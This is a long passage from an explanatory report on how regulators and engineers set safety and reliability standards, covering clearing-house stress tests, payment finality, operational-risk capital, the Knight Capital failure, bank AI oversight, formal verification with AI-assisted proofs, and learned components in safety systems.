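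A breach, where the price moves further than the margin allows, costs the clearing house money only if the member also defaults. Suppose a member defaults once in 100 years. If defaults were independent of prices, a default would coincide with a breach once in 10,000 years. But large price moves cause defaults. If every default coincided with a breach, the clearing house would face an uncovered loss once in 100 years. This is another common-cause failure, which multiplying the two probabilities would miss.

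The principles therefore add a second layer, which does not depend on how likely a default is. Every clearing house must hold enough to survive the default of the member that would cause it the largest loss in "extreme but plausible market conditions". A clearing house that handles more complex risks, or is systemically important in several countries, must be able to survive the default of the two largest. For example:

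| Member | Loss in the stress scenario | Margin held | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 million | €500 million | €400 million |
| B | €600 million | €350 million | €250 million |
| C | €450 million | €300 million | €150 million |

A clearing house that has to survive one default needs €400 million on top of the margin, and one that has to survive two needs €650 million. Much of this money usually comes from a default fund that all members pay into. If A, B and C all defaulted at once, even the larger sum would be €150 million too small. The clearing house's rules must specify in advance who would bear such a loss.

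This second layer resembles the design-basis accidents of nuclear regulation and has the same weakness, because somebody must decide which price moves are plausible. Clearing houses must run the stress tests daily and review the scenarios at least monthly. The scenarios must include the largest relevant price swings on record and some that have never happened.

In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader in electricity contracts, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm after the gap between German and Nordic power prices moved sharply against him. The loss exceeded his margin by about €114 million. Nasdaq's own money covered €7 million of that, and the rest came from a default fund financed by other members, who had no part in his trades.

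### When is a payment final?

On the afternoon of 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day for currency trades. In return, they expected dollars in New York, where it was still morning, but the dollars did not arrive.

Under the principles, a system that settles two linked obligations must now make each one final if and only if the other is final too. All settlement systems must also provide "clear and certain final settlement", preferably during the agreed day and at the latest by its end, and neither rule includes a percentage.

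A payment is legally final when neither the payer nor a liquidator winding up the payer can revoke it. A court may later order the recipient to hand over the same sum, but that creates a new debt and leaves the original transfer in place. Some countries' bankruptcy laws used to date a bank's failure from the preceding midnight, so a liquidator could cancel payments the bank had made that morning. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 stopped this for the systems it covers.

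Regulators care about finality because recipients pass money on. If a liquidator cancels a payment from bank A to bank B after B has used the money to pay bank C, B may be unable to pay its other debts, and its creditors may then be unable to pay theirs. A clearing house can hold a deposit against a bad price move, but B would need spare money to cover every payment it had received that might still be reversed.

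Even so, CPMI and IOSCO ask for "a high degree of certainty" in the legal basis, not absolute certainty. The remaining doubt is about how a court would read the law. Lawyers can mostly resolve that doubt before the system opens, and it does not give each payment a separate chance of being reversed.

A Bitcoin payment is final only with some probability. Transactions are recorded in a chain of blocks, and computers compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a great deal of calculation, a method called proof of work. The network follows whichever version of the chain contains the most work. A dishonest payer can therefore make a payment, secretly build a version of the chain without it, and publish that version once it is ahead, which removes the payment from the record. Each block added after the payment increases the work the attacker must do to catch up.

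Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, calculated the attacker's chances in the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin. An attacker who controls 10% of the network's computing power has a 0.09% chance of overtaking the rest of the network once five blocks have followed the payment, and about one chance in 800,000 after ten. For an attacker with 30%, the chances are 18% and 4%. Nakamoto also calculated how many further blocks a recipient must wait for to bring the chance below 0.1%. The last column assumes Bitcoin's average of ten minutes per block.

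| Attacker's share of computing power | Further blocks needed | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 57 hours |

The chance of reversal shrinks as the recipient waits but never reaches zero, and an attacker with more than half the computing power will eventually succeed however long the wait. Unlike the failure rate of a valve, these figures give the chance that an attack works if somebody with a given share of computing power attempts it. Nobody knows what share a future attacker will control, or which payments will be worth attacking.

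In 2022 CPMI and IOSCO published guidance on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The guidance applies the finality principle to systemically important stablecoin systems, whatever technology they use. The operator must define when a transfer becomes irrevocable and disclose whether the technical record and the legal position could differ. Even if a reversal on the ledger is very unlikely, the system still needs a rule about who owns the money.

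### A loss expected once in a thousand years

Banks must hold capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Some of it covers operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, mistakes, computer failures and similar events. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) trace the term's popularity to the 1995 collapse of Barings bank, after a trader hid his bets on Asian markets from its managers.

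In the 2000s, the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, began to let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they must hold against operational losses. This capital had to cover a full year's losses with 99.9% probability, so it should prove too small in only one year in a thousand. A bank had to use at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the method. It combined these records with data on other banks' losses and experts' estimates of what might happen.

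Most banks modelled how many losses they would suffer in a year and how large each would be, then combined the two. Suppose a bank has ten serious losses a year. In a thousand years it would have 10,000, and the 99.9% figure would be close to the largest of them, because one enormous loss usually dominates the worst year. Five years of records contain only 50 losses, so the bank has to estimate anything beyond them from the curve it has fitted.

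Peters and colleagues simulate a small bank with ten such losses a year. Half of these losses exceed about €22,000, and their logarithms follow a bell curve with a width, σ, of 2.5. Only one loss in 10,000 lies more than 3.72 widths above the middle of that curve, so the 99.9% figure is about

e^(10 + 3.72σ) euros

An analyst who estimated σ from 50 losses would usually get a value between 2.0 and 3.0. Those values give very different amounts of capital:

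| Estimated σ | 99.9% annual loss |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | €37 million |
| 2.5 (the true value) | €240 million |
| 3.0 | €1.5 billion |

Even this spread assumes that the analyst has chosen the right type of curve. Waiting ten years would probably not reveal the error either. A bank whose figure is correct has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a loss that exceeds it. If losses of that size actually come once a century, the chance is still 90%.

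Giulio Mignola was head of operational risk at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and chaired ORX, a group of banks that pool their loss records. In *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data* (2010), he described many of the difficulties as "insurmountable". He also told a London conference that Basel's 99.9% standard for operational risk was fundamentally flawed because one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the data, according to Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*.

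In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016), the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the models. It said that they were too complex, and that banks built them in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. The Committee did not cite the shortage of data, although that shortage helps explain why equally competent modellers could reach such different answers. The proposed replacement was a single formula based on a bank's accounts and its average past losses.

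Mignola was also among the critics of the new approach. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), risk specialists at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse writing as individuals, calculated that required capital would differ by at most 50% between two banks of similar size, one with the safest loss record the formula could distinguish and one with the riskiest. Under the old type of model, it would differ by a factor of more than 30. The new requirement would cover a year's losses with 99% probability at some banks and more than 99.9999% at others. They also complained that a bank's managers could do little to reduce its required capital by reducing its risks.

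Peters and colleagues found that the capital a bank needs under the formula could more than double from one year to the next even though the bank's risk had not changed. A bank with a business indicator (the formula's measure of size) of €2 billion and no losses in the past ten years needs €191 million. A single loss of €600 million raises that to €381 million, and the bank has to hold the extra capital only after the loss it might have helped to absorb. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* reports that practitioners called the Committee's proposal a "tantrum-like reaction" without support in the evidence.

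These are good objections to the formula, but they don't show that the 99.9% estimate is reliable. When Mignola and colleagues tested the two approaches on simulated banks, they generated the losses from one type of curve and then fitted the same type of curve to them. The internal model therefore started with the right shape, which no real bank can know. Banks were divided. The Clearing House (2016), a trade association of large banks, joined other industry groups in supporting the withdrawal, but asked the Committee to show the evidence behind the new formula's numbers.

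The Committee adopted a revised formula in December 2017, and national regulators may choose to ignore a bank's past losses when they apply it. According to Katalysys' *UK Basel 3.1*, Britain will replace all its existing methods on 1 January 2027. Regulators still set a minimum capital requirement, but they no longer claim to know how often that capital would be enough. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks will still use their models for Pillar 2, the part of the capital rules in which supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its risks.

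### Assuming that systems will fail

Capital can cover the losses from a failed computer system but can't restore payments. In 2021 the Basel Committee advised banks to assume that disruptions will occur, and British regulators made similar rules. A British bank has to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable, and test whether it could stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. The reasoning resembles that behind IEC 62304's safety classes for medical software.

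Payment systems, clearing houses and the other infrastructures have a stricter target. Their plans must include a second site and be designed to restore critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption and to complete the day's settlement even in extreme circumstances. The infrastructures must also hold shareholder-funded liquid assets worth at least six months of operating expenses, so that they can recover or close down in an orderly way.

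A target for average availability would give weaker protection. A system that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Few people will notice if those hours are spread over interruptions of a few minutes, but if they come all at once, banks may end the day without money they were counting on. The two-hour target limits the length of each interruption, however rare interruptions are. CPMI and IOSCO also require infrastructures to set reliability objectives, which operators commonly express as percentages.

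A system can still miss its recovery target. On 23 October 2020, TARGET2, then the euro area's main system for large payments, stopped for about ten hours because of a software defect in a network device. After a cyberattack, restarting quickly may also bring back corrupted data or let the attacker in again. In separate 2016 guidance, CPMI and IOSCO kept the two-hour target but told operators to use judgement if resuming would make matters worse.

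### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two hours is far too long for some failures. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), part of a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the regulator's findings.

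Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders.

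The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but they were not set up as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

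A failure rate would have been little use here. The router had run for years without this fault, but that record gave no evidence about how a new installation on seven of eight servers would behave. An American rule in force since 2011 already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. A control of this kind is a guard, a simple component that checks another and overrides it when it leaves a safe range, whatever the cause.

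Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, and at that pace a working limit would have stopped the orders after about a second. Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

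Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A fixed limit is easier to verify than a small probability, but someone still has to test that it stops orders that exceed it. The SEC observes that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event.

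### Models, and AI that falls outside the rules

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price contracts and to detect fraud. From 2011, a letter known as SR 11-7 set out what American supervisors expected of these models. In April 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

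Under the guidance, validation normally takes place before a bank first uses a model. The validators examine the model's assumptions and data, and compare its outputs with what later happened. Monitoring then continues for as long as the bank uses the model, because customers and markets change. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. The agencies also advise banks to consider the risk from all their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumption and go wrong at once. They accept that substantial risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

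The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not set a required level of accuracy, so each bank decides how much error is acceptable for each use.

The definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which would probably include an order router like Knight's. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because these are new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, remain covered.

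Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

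The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed on November 4 with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", from a recent executive order, for what most people call AI. Its central idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that the system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

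For more serious uses, a bank might require a person to approve each action, or have someone monitor the system with the authority and practical ability to step in. Monitoring can fail, as it did at Knight, where senior staff saw the positions growing on their screens that morning but the orders continued. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, but its framework creates no enforceable requirements.

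Banks therefore have no standard for generative AI equivalent to the 99% that clearing houses must meet and check every day. The binding protections are older and apply regardless of how a decision was made. For example, a broker's pre-trade limit applies to an order from an AI agent just as it would to one from a person or a program like Knight's.

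## Who requires a mathematical proof, and what does it guarantee?

None of the medical, industrial or financial rules described so far requires developers to prove mathematically that their software is safe. Aviation rules allow proof to replace some testing, and railway companies often choose to use it. Only the highest grades of security certification require formal models of a product.

### Proving a dose limit

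Suppose a hospital patient presses a button to receive a painkiller, and the pump may deliver at most 10 mg an hour. Its controller keeps a running total of the drug given and follows three rules:

- If a requested dose would bring the total to 10 mg or less, deliver it and update the total.
- If the dose would bring the total above 10 mg, deliver nothing and leave the total alone.
- At the start of each hour, set the total back to zero.

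These rules are the model, and the property to prove is that the total never exceeds 10 mg. The total starts at zero, so the property holds at first. Suppose it holds at some moment. The controller may then deliver a dose, but only after checking that the new total is at most 10 mg. It may also refuse a dose, which leaves the total unchanged, or reset the total to zero. None of these events can break the property, so it holds for any sequence of requests, however long.

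Proofs about real programs use the same kind of reasoning but can have thousands of cases. Engineers usually write them with a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean that checks every step.

The pump can still deliver an overdose even though the proof is valid. A patient who receives 10 mg at 12:59 and another 10 mg at 13:01 gets 20 mg in two minutes. The doctors wanted a limit for any 60-minute period, but the specification set one for each hour on the clock.

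The program may also differ from the model. Suppose it stores the total dose in tenths of a milligram, using a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. With 10 mg already given, a faulty request for 20 mg makes the sum 100 + 200 = 300, which wraps round to 44, so the request passes the check and the pump delivers it. A proof about the actual code would expose this error, but it would still depend on the motor delivering the amount commanded, the nurse loading the right strength of drug, and the total surviving a power cut.

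### Who asks for proof

American and European aviation authorities accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. Developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and reviewers inspect the results. Developers also measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a warning might sound if the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. These activities do not produce a failure rate, and tests based on the requirements will not reveal a missing requirement.

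A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the reviews and tests with formal methods, but does not require them to. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs on the A380.

Railways adopted proof earlier. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract description of the system and the properties it must always satisfy, such as keeping two trains out of the same section of track. They add detail in stages and prove that each stage is consistent with the one before, until a tool can translate the description into code. The line 14 software required nearly 28,000 proofs and came to about 86,000 lines of code. The developers reported that later testing and service revealed no errors in it. European railway standards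 recommend formal methods most strongly for the highest safety levels but, like IEC 61508, allow alternatives.

Security certification comes closest to requiring proof. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven grades. For the highest grade, developers must write formal models of the product's security rules and high-level design and prove that the two correspond.

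Mondex, a payment card that stored money on its chip, reached the top grade of an earlier European scheme in 1999. Its designers proved by hand that no sequence of transfers could create money, and that the cards would account for any money lost in an interrupted transfer. The work exposed a flaw in one of the card's secondary protocols. The proofs linked an abstract model to a more detailed design but did not cover the code on the chip.

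### What proofs have missed

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor, so an error in the compiler can put a fault into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. If CompCert accepts a program whose behaviour C defines, the assembly code it produces should behave the same way.

Around 2010, researchers ran random programs through CompCert and ten other compilers and looked for results that differed, since a compiler that disagreed with the rest had probably made a mistake. They reported 325 bugs. In CompCert they found six that silently produced wrong code, including one that made the program treat −1 as larger than 1. All six were in a part that the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert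 and found no wrong-code errors in its next version, but they found some in every other compiler they tested.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe later errors in the unverified code that writes out the final instructions. A mistake in a routine for copying memory made CompCert emit wrong code without warning on four types of processor. They also describe specifications that were wrong about which registers (a processor's small internal stores) certain operations overwrite. These seem to have done no harm, but a developer could have added an improvement to the compiler, proved it correct, and still obtained wrong code.

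Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
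| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs had therefore worked, and the remaining errors were concentrated in a few hundred lines around the proved code. A set of tests aimed at those lines could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

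### Where aircraft accidents begin

Proof addresses only one part of safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, which the pump can illustrate:

| Step | What engineers do | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world in which the system will work | Patients, nurses, drug strengths, power cuts |
| 2. System requirements | State what the system should achieve | Relieve pain when the patient presses the button |
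| 3. Hazard analysis | Find circumstances that could lead to harm | Too much of the drug in a short time |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set limits on behaviour and acceptable failure rates | No more than 10 mg in each clock hour |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | Notice that this limit allows 20 mg in two minutes |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | The three rules for the running total |
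| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements | Prove that the code keeps the total within 10 mg |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all this work justifies the claim of safety | Combine the proof with tests of the motor and sensors |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification (step 7). All the failures trace back to requirements validation (step 5), sometimes because of mistakes in the four steps before it.

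Their example is the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The mistake in MCAS, which relied on a single faulty sensor, was in its requirements. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted nose-down command from MCAS. But it had not simulated the false sensor reading that caused such a command and also set off several other alarms.

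*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a less serious case. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The mistake was in the requirements for judging a computer's health.

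This record comes from an industry that already spends heavily on reviews and tests, so it does not show that coding errors are harmless. Coding errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients. For aircraft, though, proof would probably do more to reduce testing costs than to prevent accidents. Tony Hoare, a founder of formal verification, conceded in 1996 that the world did not suffer significantly from the kind of problem his field had set out to solve.

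### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Proof can also help justify a failure probability. Littlewood and Rushby consider a system such as a reactor protection system, with two channels that can each shut the reactor down. Channel A is complex and fails once in 1,000 demands, a figure that testing can support. Channel B is so simple that its developers may have removed every dangerous fault, and they have proved it correct. Assessors judge that there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one possible demand.

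If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails whenever A does. The system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then at most

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary channels would be a mistake because the channels, like Knight and Leveson's programs, tend to fail on the same demands. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each channel has a pfd of 0.001, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, a hundred times the product of their pfds. When one channel fails, the demand must have been hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

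Whether B contains a fault is fixed once its developers finish building it, and does not vary from one demand to the next. If assessors know both probabilities, they learn nothing more about whether B is perfect when A fails on a particular demand, so they can multiply the two probabilities.

In practice, assessors have to estimate the probabilities, and the same evidence may affect both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors should also doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for such common causes, suggesting 0.00001, which brings the total to about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Better channels would not reduce this total much. If both figures were 0.0001, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the allowance would keep the total at about 0.00001.

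B may be imperfect even with a valid proof, because the specification may be wrong. Assessors can use the proof, along with tests and a careful review of the specification, to lower their estimate of the chance that B is imperfect. That estimate is the weakest part of the method, because assessors can run thousands of demands through A but can't build a hundred versions of B and count how many contain a fault. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience choosing such a number, and they describe 0.01 as deliberately cautious.

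Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, to a system that assessors are 95% confident is free of faults. They calculate that a run without failures then justifies predicting about ten times as many further hours without one. A new aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its service life but for only 100,000 in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. Each year's experience then supports the next year's larger fleet. They accept the objection of Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, that this exposes the first users to a higher estimated risk than later ones, but they consider it ethical as long as the early risk is itself tolerable.

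### Cheaper proofs, uncertain specifications

Cost used to be the main obstacle to proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. Its 8,700 lines of C code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day per line of code (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). Even then, the proof did not cover complex functions such as memory management, which were outside the kernel (*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems*, 2026). Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such work vastly cheaper. An AI system that writes an invalid proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the system can try again.

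Costs have since fallen sharply. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small kernel written for teaching, in 102 days. Subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra. The agents still needed human direction, which came in 6,058 prompts (about 59 a day) with a median length of 13 words. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is rough because the two kernels and the properties proved about them differ.

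A project that pays for each use of a model may spend much more. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that AI proofs for seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at $12.60 for each of 70,000 to 140,000 goals. But the tools are becoming cheaper and more successful. The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reached success rates of up to 100% on two of five sets of test problems, and cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor.

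Some commercial developers already prove code as they write it. A talk published by Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, quotes an engineer on Microsoft's main cryptographic library as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that verification stops being an extra cost once AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software.

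Kleppmann expected the specification to become the difficult part, and the evidence so far supports him. AI models can write useful specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

But models do worse when the program they are given is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs, and only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both well formed and consistent with the stated requirement. Most faulty programs that reached verification failed it, as they should. When one passed, it was usually because the faulty code had misled the model, and less often because the specification was too weak. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, misleading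 code accounted for 82% of these cases. A model that read the pump's code might likewise assume that the doctors wanted the hourly reset, and then prove that the pump resets its total every hour.

Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer does not reliably help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example in which eight of 30 attempts made the same mistake and only five were correct, so the most common answer was wrong. The paper proposes having a model write the specification separately in two formal languages, and accepting it only if another program proves that the two versions are equivalent. This should catch many translation errors, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that affects both versions, such as reading "10 mg an hour" as a limit for each hour on the clock.

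## Where may a learned component be used in a safety system?

A proof needs a specification, and engineers often train a component because nobody can write one. For example, a warehouse robot that carries pallets must stop before it hits anyone. In a conventional design, the robot brakes when a laser scanner detects anything within a set distance, so it also stops for empty boxes and loose plastic sheeting. With a camera and a trained image-recognition model, the robot could stop only for people, but no programmer can list the pixel patterns that make up a person.

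ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety systems, explains why the usual ways of checking software work poorly on a learned model.

### What learning breaks

The developers of the camera model choose training pictures and a measure of error instead of writing a detailed specification, so an assessor has no individual requirements to trace to code and tests. For example, the training set may include pictures of people kneeling, but it contains no written rule that a kneeling person counts as a person. Of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, the detailed description of how the system will work is largely missing.

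The developers also cannot deal with one danger at a time. Suppose their hazard analysis identifies two dangers: people who kneel and people who wear dark clothes in dim light. In a conventional design, engineers would try to give each danger its own safeguard and test it separately. With a learned model, they add pictures of both and retrain. Training on any of the pictures adjusts the same numbers in the model, so adding pictures of dark clothes may make it worse at recognising people who kneel.

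Measuring how much code the tests have run also reveals very little about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. If an ordinary program has a separate branch for reversing, a test of reversing runs that branch, and testers can check that they have tried every branch. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so one picture may run nearly all of its code.

A trained model usually gives the same answer to exactly the same input. It can still seem random, because a new shadow or a little sensor noise may change the answer, and nobody can predict which small changes will matter. Attackers can exploit this. ISO/IEC cites experiments in which stickers on an object greatly changed a model's result.

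Finally, the model can become less accurate without changing. In data drift, the inputs start to differ from the training data, for instance when the warehouse replaces its lamps or staff put on winter coats. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. ISO/IEC gives the example of a model that estimates how close an operator can safely come to a machine. If the machine later runs faster, the old distance is too short.

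These are all systematic failures, which a better processor would not prevent. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments because AI methods differ so much from the methods in conventional standards.

### A row in a table from 2010

The software part of IEC 61508 lists AI in its table of software architecture techniques. The table gives no recommendation for AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chipmaker Analog Devices, interprets this as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1.

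The full entry, however, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Neighbouring entries include retrying a failed operation and shutting down less important functions, which are ways for a running program to cope with a fault. Read literally, the entry covers something like a program that notices a broken sensor and works out the missing value from other sensors, but not a model that recognises people. Analog Devices also quotes the standard's description of the technique, in which AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

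The literal reading fits the text better, and others seem to have read it the same way. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, found that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI.

Developers gain little from this reading, though, because the rest of the standard still applies. ISO/IEC reviewed the software tables and found that many techniques, such as error-detecting codes, work equally well with AI, but others do not. Developers are supposed to trace every safety requirement into the software, but a requirement to detect all pedestrians leaves unclear whether somebody in a wheelchair counts. Rules on programming languages suit the code that runs a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Even on the broad reading, developers could use AI above SIL 1 if they justified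 it.

In 2024 ISO/IEC said the entry was under review for future editions. The draft of the third edition instead handles AI by sorting software into classes taken from TR 5469.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's scheme classifies AI by what it does in the system, which is its usage level, and by how well anyone can check it. The examples here apply the usage levels to the warehouse robot.

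| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can act on the AI's decision automatically | A camera model triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model reports that the laser scanner is dirty |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the braking function |
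| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the dirt report |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model plans routes, which changes how often the robot has to brake for people |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated so that it cannot affect it | A model sorts delivery records on a separate computer |

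The technology class answers the second question. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula with a few numbers that an engineer has chosen. Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Class III is AI for which developers cannot identify such methods. One component may contain parts from different classes. The library code that does a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

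| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At level D the class does not matter, because safety comes from isolating the model. Level D is also the only level at which a model may continue learning in service.

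The finding on class III is partly true by definition, since the class consists of AI for which developers lack adequate methods. Deciding which systems belong in it is harder, and the scheme leaves that to a judgement about each application. A system could move from class III to class II if researchers found a suitable way to check it.

TR 5469 contains no requirements, but Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of how engineers think things should be done. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect certification bodies to ask for compliance with documents of this kind.

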